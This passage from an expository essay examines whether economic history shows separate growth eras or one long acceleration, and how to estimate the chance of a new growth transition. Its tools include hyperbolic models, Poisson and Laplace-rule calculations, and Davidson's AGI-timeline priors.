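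The limits affect how long a faster mode of growth could last more than whether it could begin. Hanson calculates that even a comparatively slow mode, in which the economy doubled every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years.

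## Were there separate jumps or one long acceleration?

Hanson's forecast assumes that farming and industry each began a separate era with its own growth rate. If growth has instead accelerated continuously, the Industrial Revolution was part of that acceleration, and it is a mistake to ask how often such revolutions happen. A forecast would then depend on whether growth is still accelerating.

The two views disagree most about the farming era. If farming was a distinct mode, the growth rate should have stayed roughly constant from the first villages until a few centuries ago, whereas under one long acceleration it should have risen throughout. The early population figures are too poor to settle this directly, so the debate has mostly been about which equation to accept by default.

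### How a curve reaches infinity

Most of the continuous models use one equation, in which the growth rate depends on size:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, s is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly y affects its own growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as y gets larger, and if B is negative, it falls.

To see where a positive B leads, write the growth rate as (dy/dt)/y and collect the terms in y on one side:

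y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side falls steadily as time passes. When it hits zero, y is infinite, and this happens after

t* = 1/(B × s × y₀^B) = 1/(B × starting growth rate)

Suppose B is 0.5 and an economy of size 1 is growing at 1% a year. It will reach infinity in 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. Each time it quadruples, its growth rate doubles, so the next quadrupling takes half as long.

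| Years from the start | Size | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% |
| 150 | 16 | 4% |
| 175 | 64 | 8% |
| 187.5 | 256 | 16% |
| 200 | infinite | infinite |

Any B above zero ends this way, and a smaller B only postpones the date.

### Two papers from 1960

Edward Deevey, whose prehistoric population guesses many later writers borrowed, published a graph of them in *Scientific American* in 1960. He put both the number of people and the time before the present on logarithmic scales. The graph showed three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry, rising along a roughly straight line. On those scales, steady exponential growth would flatten out towards the present, whereas a straight line means that growth is accelerating towards infinity at about the present day. The graph can support both sides of the later dispute, since the waves suggest separate jumps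 and the line suggests one long acceleration.

In the same year Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation to 2,000 years of world population:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This is the curve above with B very close to 1. They had a reason for choosing it. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, then together they also grow at 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact between people at all. Real people compete with one another and copy one another's inventions. If copying matters more than competition, a larger population should grow faster.

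The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The table compares the equation with what happened.

| Year | Population by the equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the much-mocked equation's population forecasts were, if anything, too low. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s. By the late 1970s it was below the rate the equation predicted, and in the mid-1990s the population itself fell behind the forecast.

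Population left the curve because people had fewer children. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Famine and overcrowding, which many people feared in 1960, contributed little.

### Kremer's loop

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper gave an economic explanation for the curve. A larger population has more ideas, and each idea raises the output of the whole population because everyone can use it at once, unlike a field. In a Malthusian economy, the extra output soon supports more people, who have more ideas in turn.

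Let output be A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1 because land is limited. Malthusian pressure keeps output per person constant, so A must grow in proportion to P^(1−α). Suppose each person is equally likely to have an idea and each idea raises technology by a fixed percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to P, and so is the growth rate of population. This gives B = 1, the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

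Later work changed the assumption about ideas. Perhaps an idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, or perhaps each discovery makes the next one harder. If φ measures how far existing technology helps people find more, with 1 for Kremer's case and 0 for fixed amounts, then

B = 1 − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, φ = 0 gives B = 2/3, so population still explodes even if past discoveries don't help produce new ones. But Roodman reads work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues as implying a φ of about −2.1 in recent American research data, which makes B about −0.03 and eliminates the acceleration. Ben Garfinkel similarly finds in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with parameters estimated from newer data.

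This doesn't refute the loop, because other feedbacks into growth also matter. In Roodman's model, people reinvest output in machines and skills as well as in children and ideas, and growth still explodes unless ideas are getting harder to find far faster than the American data suggest.

In one of two tests of his theory, Kremer regressed population growth on population size, using data from a million years ago to 1960, and estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of about 0.11. Given how people had made up the early figures, this shows little more than that growth is faster now than it used to be.

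His other, more original test uses the rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age, which cut off several groups of people who until then had shared roughly the same technology. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500, and it had. Europe, Asia and Africa together supported about five people per square kilometre. The Americas, with farming and cities but no iron tools, had about 0.4. Australia, where everyone still foraged, had about 0.03. Tasmania had simpler tools than the mainland, and on tiny Flinders Island the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier.

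The ordering is striking, and it doesn't depend on a guess about world population in antiquity. Some historians put the population of the Americas several times higher than Kremer did, but even their estimates leave the Americas well behind the Old World. Still, there are only five regions, and they differed in much more than size. Jared Diamond pointed out that Eurasia had far more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. The comparison supports the claim that large, connected populations develop more technology, but it doesn't show that growth followed one smooth curve for 10,000 years.

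### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve can't be right in detail, since plagues, wars and lucky inventions all affect growth. Roodman built a growth model in which a random shock arrives at every moment and affects all later growth. If a plague delays an invention by a century, output is lower for that century and the inventions that follow are delayed too. Rerunning the model from the same starting point therefore gives very different dates for the take-off. Garfinkel notes that in roughly a quarter of the reruns from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1.

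Roodman prefers to fit the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman calls this result implausible, but he regards it as a challenge to the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

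The date is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. It moved to 2050 when Roodman sharply lowered the early output figures and to 2043 when he raised them. When he included the guesses for the million years before farming, the date was 2041 or 2060, depending on how he treated the years since 1950. Starting from a million years ago, the fitted model gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, but starting from 10,000 BC it makes a take-off almost certain. One set of parameters evidently can't describe both periods, and Roodman suggests that the arrival of language may have changed the process.

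Recent data matter more to the forecast. With the series stopped in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data pushed that date back 16 years, to 2047. The forecast deserves little confidence because its date receded almost as fast as time passed.

The formula for t* shows why. If we ignore random shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 should already have been growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. The world economy was growing at about 3%. From that starting rate, a curve with the same B would reach infinity around 2080.

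Roodman acknowledges that the model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. One miss of that size means little, but output was above the model's central forecasts throughout the first century of industry and has been below them since 1960. If growth were a smooth trend plus independent shocks, the errors should rarely stay in one direction for so long, which suggests that the model leaves out something important.

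### One step or a noisy curve?

Garfinkel thinks a model of one long acceleration may leave out the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he compares a single acceleration since the start of farming with a one-off step, in which some barrier to growth gave way over a few centuries. He found very little support for the long acceleration in the premodern data. When he fitted the model's equation to population figures up to 1700, the confidence interval for B, which is positive if growth accelerates as population rises, ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration.

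Garfinkel distrusts those figures, so he puts more weight on history. Most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a break. If the number of people drives the number of ideas, it is odd that the break came in Britain, when China had about thirty times as many people and a similarly advanced economy. The sources of growth also seem to have changed. On Garfinkel's account, Chinese growth between AD 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and only a little from better machines. Farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants, either by burning them or by feeding them to people and animals, which put a soft limit on output per person until coal removed it.

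Paul Christiano answered that this gives too much credit to the model with three exponential eras, which has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola. Even if someone starts out thinking the two kinds of model equally likely, the probability given to the three-era model is spread over many more versions, so each version starts out less likely. A close fit by the best version is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. He also denied that two sudden jumps are more plausible in advance than growth that rises continuously but irregularly. When he simulated this irregular growth, the results often looked like separate eras joined together.

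Christiano also objected to the list of differences between farming and industrial economies. If half a dozen separate factors raise growth, and they change at different times, growth should rise gradually. A sudden jump requires a reason for them all to change at once. He accepted that farming may have had one. If people's food is the sum of what they find and what they grow, and only the amount they grow is increasing, growth will jump when that amount overtakes what they find. He saw no equally clear mechanism for industry. Garfinkel replied that the changes may have set one another off, as in Robert Allen's account of high British wages and cheap coal, but admitted that such chains of causes are never quite satisfying.

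Christiano calculates that if output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody believes it grew that much, so on these figures growth must have sped up well before factories appeared. But if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is not absurd. The answer therefore depends on the notoriously unreliable estimate for AD 1 and on whether the centuries after 1500 belong to the farming era or to the transition out of it. If that transition can last three centuries, separate jumps can explain nearly everything that one long acceleration can.

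In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Roodman objected that parts of it tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero leads to an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce them. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that an industrial economy existed two million years ago but was too small to notice.

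Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, added that aggregate figures can mislead either way. Every improvement eventually stops adding to growth, as tractors do once every farm has one, so a smooth rise in output may consist of many successive improvements that each level off. National and world figures can also make a sudden change look gradual because it began in a small sector. A spectacular advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because nearly everyone farmed.

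### What Erdil defended and what he gave up

In 2022 the researcher Ege Erdil defended separate phases in another online debate. He argued that industrialization brought many changes together, including smaller families, the growth of cities and less authoritarian government, and that a single curve doesn't explain why they coincided or why India and China, where most people lived, grew so slowly for so long. Above all, income per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries. Roodman's predictions were too low after 1820 and too high recently, which Erdil thought was the pattern to expect from fitting a hyperbola to a world that had jumped from one steady growth rate to another.

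His critics made a good point about Britain, where the jump should be clearest. British income per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose fivefold in the twentieth, so growth was still accelerating long after the supposed break. In one reconstruction, total British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781. That is slow by modern standards but about fifteen times the average for the farming era, which makes it hard to say which phase those three centuries belong to.

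Erdil had relied on a visible break in British income per person in the mid-seventeenth century. He later noticed that the Civil War might have caused the break, and that it was missing from the figures for total output. He conceded that these figures favoured a smoother model, that the evidence was less clear than he had thought, and that a hyperbola with random shocks might predict growth more accurately overall than his phases did. He still wouldn't use one to predict when growth will next change sharply. That seems reasonable, because a model can predict many small changes in growth well and still be useless for dating a large one.

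### The break in the loop

Neither Hanson's separate modes nor Roodman's hyperbola fits the period since about 1960. On Maddison's figures, world output grew nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown about 3% a year since. Erdil thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that the slowdown is an illusion, because it is hard to adjust prices for new kinds of goods. Even so, growth has not accelerated as the hyperbola requires.

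Output growth fell partly because higher incomes stopped leading to more children, which broke the link from output to population in Kremer's loop. The economist Oded Galor argues that advancing technology made education pay better, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. In Kremer's full model, too, population growth eventually falls as incomes rise. World population growth has dropped from about 2% a year to just under 1%, which directly accounts for roughly half of the fall in output growth.

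But smaller families don't explain why productivity failed to speed up. There are well over twice as many people as in 1960, and a far larger share of them are educated. On Kremer's simplest assumption, technology should now be improving more than twice as fast as it was then. It isn't, so ideas must have become harder to find or use, or population size never mattered as much as he thought.

This also weakens the claim that a continuous curve is the simpler theory. Explaining the last sixty years by the fall in births adds a break to the curve, because it assumes a change in how the economy works. This break comes two centuries later than the one Garfinkel proposes, and it slows growth.

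### Growth by equal steps

The slowdown may be older and more regular than it looks. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't attribute to the amount of labour and capital in use. It compares economists' usual assumption of exponential growth with additive growth, in which the gain is about the same size every year.

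If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year ever since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% by 1987, when productivity had doubled, and 1% twenty years later. Economists fitted two models to the years from 1947 to 1983, an additive one that assumes constant yearly gains and an exponential one that assumes a constant growth rate. When they used the models to predict the next 36 years, the additive model came close and the exponential model's predictions were much too high. In their view, there is no slowdown to explain, because the yearly gains never shrank.

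A longer test used data since 1890. It began with a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth and revised it according to how well each model had forecast productivity ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 it overwhelmingly favoured the additive model. The pattern held in most of the 23 countries tested, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60% larger than the additive model's.

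In the equation at the start of this section, additive growth means that B is −1. This is compatible with Kremer's loop, though it sounds like the opposite. If each person adds a fixed amount to technology and the number of people is constant, technology rises in a straight line. If the extra output also produces extra people, the same rule gives B = 2/3 and explosive growth. The growth path therefore depends heavily on whether higher output still increases the number of people working on new ideas. The match with the modern record is imperfect, because the number of researchers has risen greatly since 1930 and the yearly gains should have risen with it.

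Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation and that the data rule out strong acceleration, so a gentler upward curve could still be right. Output per worker can also curve upwards while productivity rises in a straight line, because people accumulate capital. And additive growth can't have been the rule for long, since a line that rises by 0.025 a year and reaches 1 in 1947 would have been at zero in 1907. The yearly gain must have increased at some point, and they find that it did so in America around 1930, when firms adopted several new technologies on a large scale. Neither of their models could have predicted that increase. Their results therefore fit a history of occasional jumps better than one of smooth acceleration, although nobody counts a jump in the 1930s as an epochal transition.

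### What each model implies about the future

If Kremer's loop had stayed intact, we would expect a large acceleration this century without any new kind of cause. But the loop has broken and population growth is fading, so the same theory implies that the growth of ideas should eventually fade too, unless something other than people, such as AI, starts to supply them. The long acceleration is therefore evidence about what would happen if the loop closed again, but little evidence about whether it will.

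Under the additive model, percentage growth keeps slowing. With 1947 set to 1, American productivity was about 2.8 in 2019, so at a gain of 0.025 a year it would take another 112 years to double. The annual gains could jump again, as they did in the 1930s, but the model does not include a probability for this.

Garfinkel thinks we should still take the possibility of explosive growth seriously even if the Industrial Revolution was a separate jump. He suggests that someone fully convinced that growth has jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate covers any time in the future, so a forecaster who cares about the next fifty years needs much more information.

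Roodman points out that jumps can also lead to a singularity if each new mode is much faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks and gave way after nine doublings, it would last eighteen weeks. A following mode 150 times faster would double output every two and a quarter hours and end in less than a day. The one after that, faster by the same factor, would last about eight minutes. An endless series of such modes would fit into less than nineteen weeks. Physical limits would stop the series, as they would stop hyperbolic growth. Roodman thinks natural resource limits might do so violently, and in one of his simulations growth uses up the resources it depends on and output collapses to zero.

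## How much can two or three events tell us?

If farming and industry were separate jumps, they make a sample of two, and a forecaster who wants a probability for the next fifty years has to estimate a rate from them. The simplest way is to treat transitions like accidents on a road, which happen at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If a period produces m events on average, the probability that it produces exactly k is

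P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

We take k to be 2. We want to estimate m, the average number of transitions we would see if the same stretch of history were rerun many times. The best single estimate is 2, but quite different values could also have produced two events. If m were 0.24, only 2.5% of reruns would contain two or more transitions. If m were 7.2, only 2.5% would contain two or fewer. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range.

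Adding events to the list narrows the interval slowly in relative terms. Three events give a range of 0.62 to 8.8, and five give 1.6 to 11.7, so the top is still about seven times the bottom. It would take about 35 events to bring the top down to twice the bottom.

### Years, births or doublings

To estimate a rate of transitions, we also have to choose a measure of exposure, the unit in which we count opportunities for one to happen. Accidents, for example, can be counted per day or per mile driven, and the two rates give different forecasts for someone who is about to drive much more.

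Calendar years are the obvious measure. A second is births, since each new person is a potential inventor. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (Kaneda and Haub 2021, for the Population Reference Bureau) estimates about 117 billion births since 190,000 BC and projects another 4 billion by 2050, or nearly 140 million a year. At a slightly lower 130 million a year, the next fifty years would bring 6.5 billion. A third measure is doublings of world output. Hanson's figures, brought up to date, give about 27 so far, and growth of 3% a year would add 2.1 more in fifty years.

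For each measure, the expected number of transitions in the next fifty years is

events so far × (exposure to come / exposure so far)

If x is the expected number of transitions in a given period, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−x). The results below illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

| Measure of exposure | So far | Next fifty years | Chance, from two events | 95% interval | Chance, from three events | Chance, from five events |
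|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1 million | 50 | 0.01% | 0.001% to 0.04% | 0.015% | 0.025% |
| Births | 117 billion | 6.5 billion | 10.5% | 1% to 33% | 15% | 24% |
| Doublings of output | 27 | 2.1 | 15% | 2% to 43% | 21% | 33% |

Counting five events instead of two a little more than doubles the estimated chance of another transition in the next fifty years, while measuring time in births instead of years multiplies it by a thousand. The choice of unit therefore matters far more to this forecast than the much-argued question of whether writing or the Scientific Revolution belongs on the list.

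The three totals don't cover the same span. Hanson counts doublings from two million years ago. Starting one million years ago, at his steady rate for the hunting era, would leave about 23 doublings and raise the estimate to 17%. The count of births starts in 190,000 BC. If half a million people were alive throughout the 800,000 years before that, and had 80 births a year per 1,000 people, the rate PRB assumes for prehistory, they would add 32 billion births and lower the estimate to 8%. A population of 9.65 million, which Kenneth Weiss's own assumptions imply, would add more than 600 billion births and lower the estimate to below 2%.

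Even the 117 billion is uncertain. PRB warns that its method may miss some births because it assumes early populations grew smoothly. A Scientific American article of the same title calls the total far too small. A larger total would lower the estimate in proportion.

Hanson sometimes adds the arrival of humans as a third event, but it can't go in the births row. The count of births starts with that arrival, so the arrival didn't happen at random during the count.

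### Which measure is defensible?

We can reject the hypothesis that a transition was equally likely in every one of the last million years. If it had been, the probability that two transitions would both fall in the last 12,000 years would be only about 1 in 7,000.

The dates look much less strange when we count births. According to PRB, about 9 billion people had been born by 8000 BC and 98 billion by 1750, so farming came about 8% of the way through human births and industry about 83%. Random events could easily fall at those points. If we count doublings instead, the two came about a third and three-fifths of the way through, which is, if anything, too regular. Two random points would make all three gaps at least as long as the shortest one here only about 2% of the time. The regularity might mean that a transition happens when the economy crosses a threshold, as Hanson suggests. But it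 deserves little weight, because the first gap depends on a guess about how many people lived two million years ago.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, offers a reason to count percentage increases. His report for Open Philanthropy forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He starts from a common economic model of research,

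dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ is again the help that existing technology gives to further research. Economists usually take φ to be below 1, because the number of researchers has grown for decades without speeding up technological progress. If R is all the research done so far, integrating the equation shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). Each 1% increase in R therefore improves technology by the same percentage, whether R is small or large. If each such improvement is equally likely to bring a breakthrough, then opportunities depend on how many times total effort has doubled, and not on the absolute amount.

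This argument counts against using raw births. If every person contributes equally, another 6.5 billion births will increase humanity's total effort by only 5.6%, or 0.08 doublings. The total has doubled 3.9 times since 50,000 BC, so two transitions in that time imply a chance of about 4% for the next fifty years, less than half the figure in the table. But people don't contribute equally. A far larger share now have the time, education and equipment to do research, and output reflects these resources better than births do.

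Doublings of output therefore seem the most defensible of the three measures. A transition is a change in the growth of the whole economy, and most theories of its cause, from Kremer's loop to Hanson's thresholds, link it to the economy's size. Two events are too few to show that 15% is a better estimate than 10% or 4%, but they are enough to contradict the assumption of a constant chance per year, which gives 0.01%.

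### Extrapolating the gaps

Another approach accepts that transitions have come faster and tries to continue the pattern. Farming began around 10,000 BC and industry around AD 1750, so the gap between them was 11,750 years. The gap from the start of humanity to farming was much longer. If each gap is the same fraction of the one before, then

next gap = (second gap)² / (first gap)

The predicted date of the next transition depends on when we say humanity began. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article starts the hunting era about two million years ago. With that start, the next gap is 69 years, so the next transition should have happened around 1820. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Starting there gives a gap of 479 years and a date of about 2230.

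The date chosen for farming matters just as much. LePoire fitted an S-shaped curve to a list of important events in the shift to farming. He estimated that the shift began about 15,000 years ago, reached its midpoint 9,000 years ago and was nearly complete 5,000 years ago. A historian could reasonably use any of these dates for the transition.

| Humanity begins | Date used for farming | Next transition |
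|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 10,000 BC | 1820 |
| 1 million years ago | 10,000 BC | 1890 |
| 300,000 years ago | 10,000 BC | 2230 |
| 300,000 years ago | 13,000 BC (beginning) | 2510 |
| 300,000 years ago | 7000 BC (midpoint) | 2010 |
| 300,000 years ago | 3000 BC (near-completion) | 1830 |

These dates span almost 700 years. The version that gives 2230 also makes the absurd prediction that another transition will follow 20 years later, another within a year of that, and infinitely many by about 2250. Two gaps can't test the rule, because any two gaps fit a constant ratio exactly.

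LePoire's six transitions, with steadily shorter phases between them, give more gaps to extrapolate from, but extending the series produces no better forecast. It implies that the next two transitions began around 2002 and 2013, and that infinitely many more followed by 2019, the year he wrote.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last n days. How confident should they be that it will rise tomorrow? Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that it has the same unknown chance, p, of rising each day, and that before any evidence every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He showed that after s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

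(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule works as if the observer had started with one success and one failure. It is useful for rare events because it never gives a probability of zero, even for something that has never happened.

Davidson applies the rule to AGI, counting each year since the founding of the field in 1956 as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years was

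65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

He then rejects this result, because the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, before they had done any research. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year chance would be 83% with two-year trials and over 99% with one-month trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also criticizes the high starting probabilities, and adds that the rule treats trials as independent when technology builds on earlier technology.

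Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, suggest a correction for events that happen over time. One can remove the dependence on trial length by working with a continuous rate and treating all orders of magnitude of that rate as equally likely beforehand. If S events have occurred over an exposure of T, the chance of at least one more over a further exposure of t is then

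1 − (T / (T + t))^S

For an event that has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil advise adding one virtual success, so S is 1. For AGI in 2020, this gives 16/80, again 20%.

The choice of rule noticeably changes the forecast for transitions. If each of the 27 doublings is a trial, Laplace's original rule gives a 19% chance of another transition within two doublings, while the continuous version gives 13%. The gap comes mostly from the one virtual success that Laplace's rule adds, which increases a count of two transitions by half but would barely change a count of a thousand.

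### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's own method keeps Laplace's framework but lets common sense and past cases set the starting point. The user makes four choices:

- when to start counting, usually 1956;
- what counts as a trial, such as a year or a 1% increase in total research;
- the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance of success on the first trial;
- the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

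After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule. The smaller the first-trial probability, 1/N, the smaller the proportion by which each failure lowers the estimate. With v = 1, someone who began at an annual chance of 1/2 would cut it to 1/66 after 64 failures, but someone who began at 1/300 would cut it only to 1/364.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson uses four groups of past cases to set it. He thinks the most relevant is the record of serious scientific fields pursuing an ambitious goal. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and suggests about 1/300 after allowing for the bias of listing only successes. He considers the record of notable mathematical conjectures least relevant; mathematicians have resolved about 1 in 170 of them a year. He also considers how many transformative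 technologies researchers are now trying to build, because a first-trial probability that implied several would arrive every decade would be too high.

The remaining group is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two such events and that the chance of another each year is proportional to that year's technological progress. He treats the resulting 1/130 a year as a ceiling, since AGI is only one of the things that might transform society. A constant chance of 1/130 a year would add up to about 32% over fifty years, twice the figure from doublings of output, although both calculations start from two events.

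Davidson gets a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 using a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per year. Counting increases in research effort raises this to 8%, because the number of AI researchers has been growing unusually fast. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system raises it to 15%. He gives each of these versions a weight of 30%, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failures so far. His central estimate is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

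He also tried starting in 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always wanted to automate their work. With every year counted equally, nearly 7,000 failed trials reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, there were only 139 to 220 trials before 1956, and the chance rose to about 3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The same problem rules out calendar years as a measure for transitions, and he solves it the same way.

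A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson agrees that AI research isn't really a series of identical trials, but replies that the framework is a way of spreading probability over the total effort required, and that more realistic models give similar answers. When he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps, the chance of success was very low at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

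That reply works only if we don't know how many steps remain. If we knew that two independent steps remained, and had failed at both since 1956, Laplace's rule would give a 4% chance of finishing by 2036 instead of 20%. With three steps, it would give under 1%.

The report's numbers are also out of date. One of its assumptions was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. The calendar-year version doesn't depend on spending. In that version, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 years of failure imply a 12% chance of AGI in the next fifty years. This is close to the 15% from doublings of output, but it forecasts a different event. It is based mainly on how often people succeeded when they were trying to build something, whereas nobody set out to start the agricultural or industrial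 revolution.

### Erdil's waiting-time model

In 2022, Ege Erdil defended the idea of separate phases of growth and used them to estimate how long the industrial phase will last. He assumed that the number of doublings in a phase follows an exponential distribution, which means that each further doubling has the same chance of being the last. He took Hanson's figures for the two completed phases, 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and added that industry had lasted about ten doublings without ending.

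The chance that the industrial phase continues for at least x more doublings is then

(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed. For x = 2 this is 86%, so there is a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 47 years at 3% growth. The formula is the continuous version of Laplace's rule with S = 2 and T = 26.4. Its agreement with the 15% in the table is therefore no independent confirmation, because both use the same two events and nearly the same exposure.

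Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which gives extremely long phases a much higher probability. Under his assumptions, the chance of a transition within two doublings falls to about 5%, and the median wait becomes about 175 doublings. That many doublings would multiply output by more than 10^50, which is surely impossible, so Erdil was right to prefer the exponential version. But he based that choice on physical limits, and could hardly have made it from two completed phases alone.

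Some readers objected that calling these periods "phases" assumes a common mechanism that two cases can't establish. Erdil replied that any long-range forecast needs some model, and that assuming a constant growth rate fits the past worse. This is a good defence of using the model as a rough starting point, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

### Are there really two cases?

All these calculations assume that someone defined a transition before counting how many had occurred, but people noticed farming and industry first and wrote the definition around them. A different definition could have produced a different count. If a transition had to improve most people's lives, for example, industry would be the only clear case, and one event in 27 doublings gives about an 8% chance of another in the next fifty years, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 36%. The confidence intervals in the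 table account for luck in how many events happened, but not for an analyst's choice of what counts as one.

The two cases aren't independent either. Industry needed cities, metalworking and enough surplus food for people who didn't farm, so an industrial revolution was hardly possible before farming. The period in which one could have happened therefore began around 10,000 BC, not a million years ago. If each kind of transition becomes possible only after the previous one, history contains one case of foragers starting to farm, one of farmers starting to industrialise, and none of an industrial economy moving on to something else.

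A forecaster who takes this view can use only the period since industry began. There have been about 19 billion births since 1750, and no further transition. Sevilla and Erdil's rule for events that have never happened gives

6.5 / (19.4 + 6.5) = 25%

for the next fifty years, or 15% with calendar years and 17% with doublings. These look like respectable estimates, and they are higher than most of those from two events. But they depend entirely on the one virtual success, since there isn't a real one. The births since 1750 are by themselves compatible with any chance from zero to about 63%.

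Perhaps farming should count several times, because it began independently in at least eleven regions. LePoire notes that cities also arose separately in Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus Valley, China and Central America. Counting eleven origins of farming and one of industry would give twelve events and raise the estimate based on doublings of output to 61%.

The eleven origins of farming should count as one case when a forecaster estimates how often new kinds of transition appear, because all eleven are examples of the same kind. They also probably shared a trigger, the warmer and steadier climate of the Holocene. We can learn from them how easily farming arises in such conditions.

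The repeated origins of farming do show that it was not a fluke. Once conditions allowed it, someone was likely to discover it, and the same may be true of other transitions. Industry provides no such evidence, because it began once and spread before any other region could develop it separately. The Americas, cut off from the rest of the world until 1492, had farming and cities for thousands of years without industrialising, which suggests that industry was harder to develop than farming or needed a larger population.

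The assumption of a constant rate is also hard to test, even when the rate is measured per doubling instead of per year. The chance per doubling might be rising because more of today's output goes to research, or falling because the easiest transitions came first or because no more are possible. Two events are compatible with either trend, so a forecaster who prefers one needs other reasons for it.

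### What a small sample can rule out

The modern rise in growth is enough to show that an economy can move to much faster growth. Two cases also count against some extreme estimates of how often such shifts happen, if we accept the model and the measure. With doublings of output as the measure, the historical record would be surprising if the chance of another shift in the next fifty years were below 2% or above 43%.

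The same two cases give almost no information about when the next transition will come. At 3% growth, Erdil's exponential model gives a 5% chance that it comes within 16 years, a 5% chance that it takes more than 2,100 years, and a median of about 250 years. Physical limits would probably stop growth long before the later date, but that conclusion comes from physics rather than from the two cases.

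An estimate this loose can still be a useful starting point for judging other evidence. Erdil calculated how strong the evidence would need to be to justify even odds of a transition within two doublings. His 14% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 6, so the evidence would have to be about six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it weren't. In 2022 he thought progress in AI fell well short of that standard. Someone who started from 0.01% would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely, and could reasonably dismiss almost anything they saw in AI research.

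## Are past transitions the right comparison?

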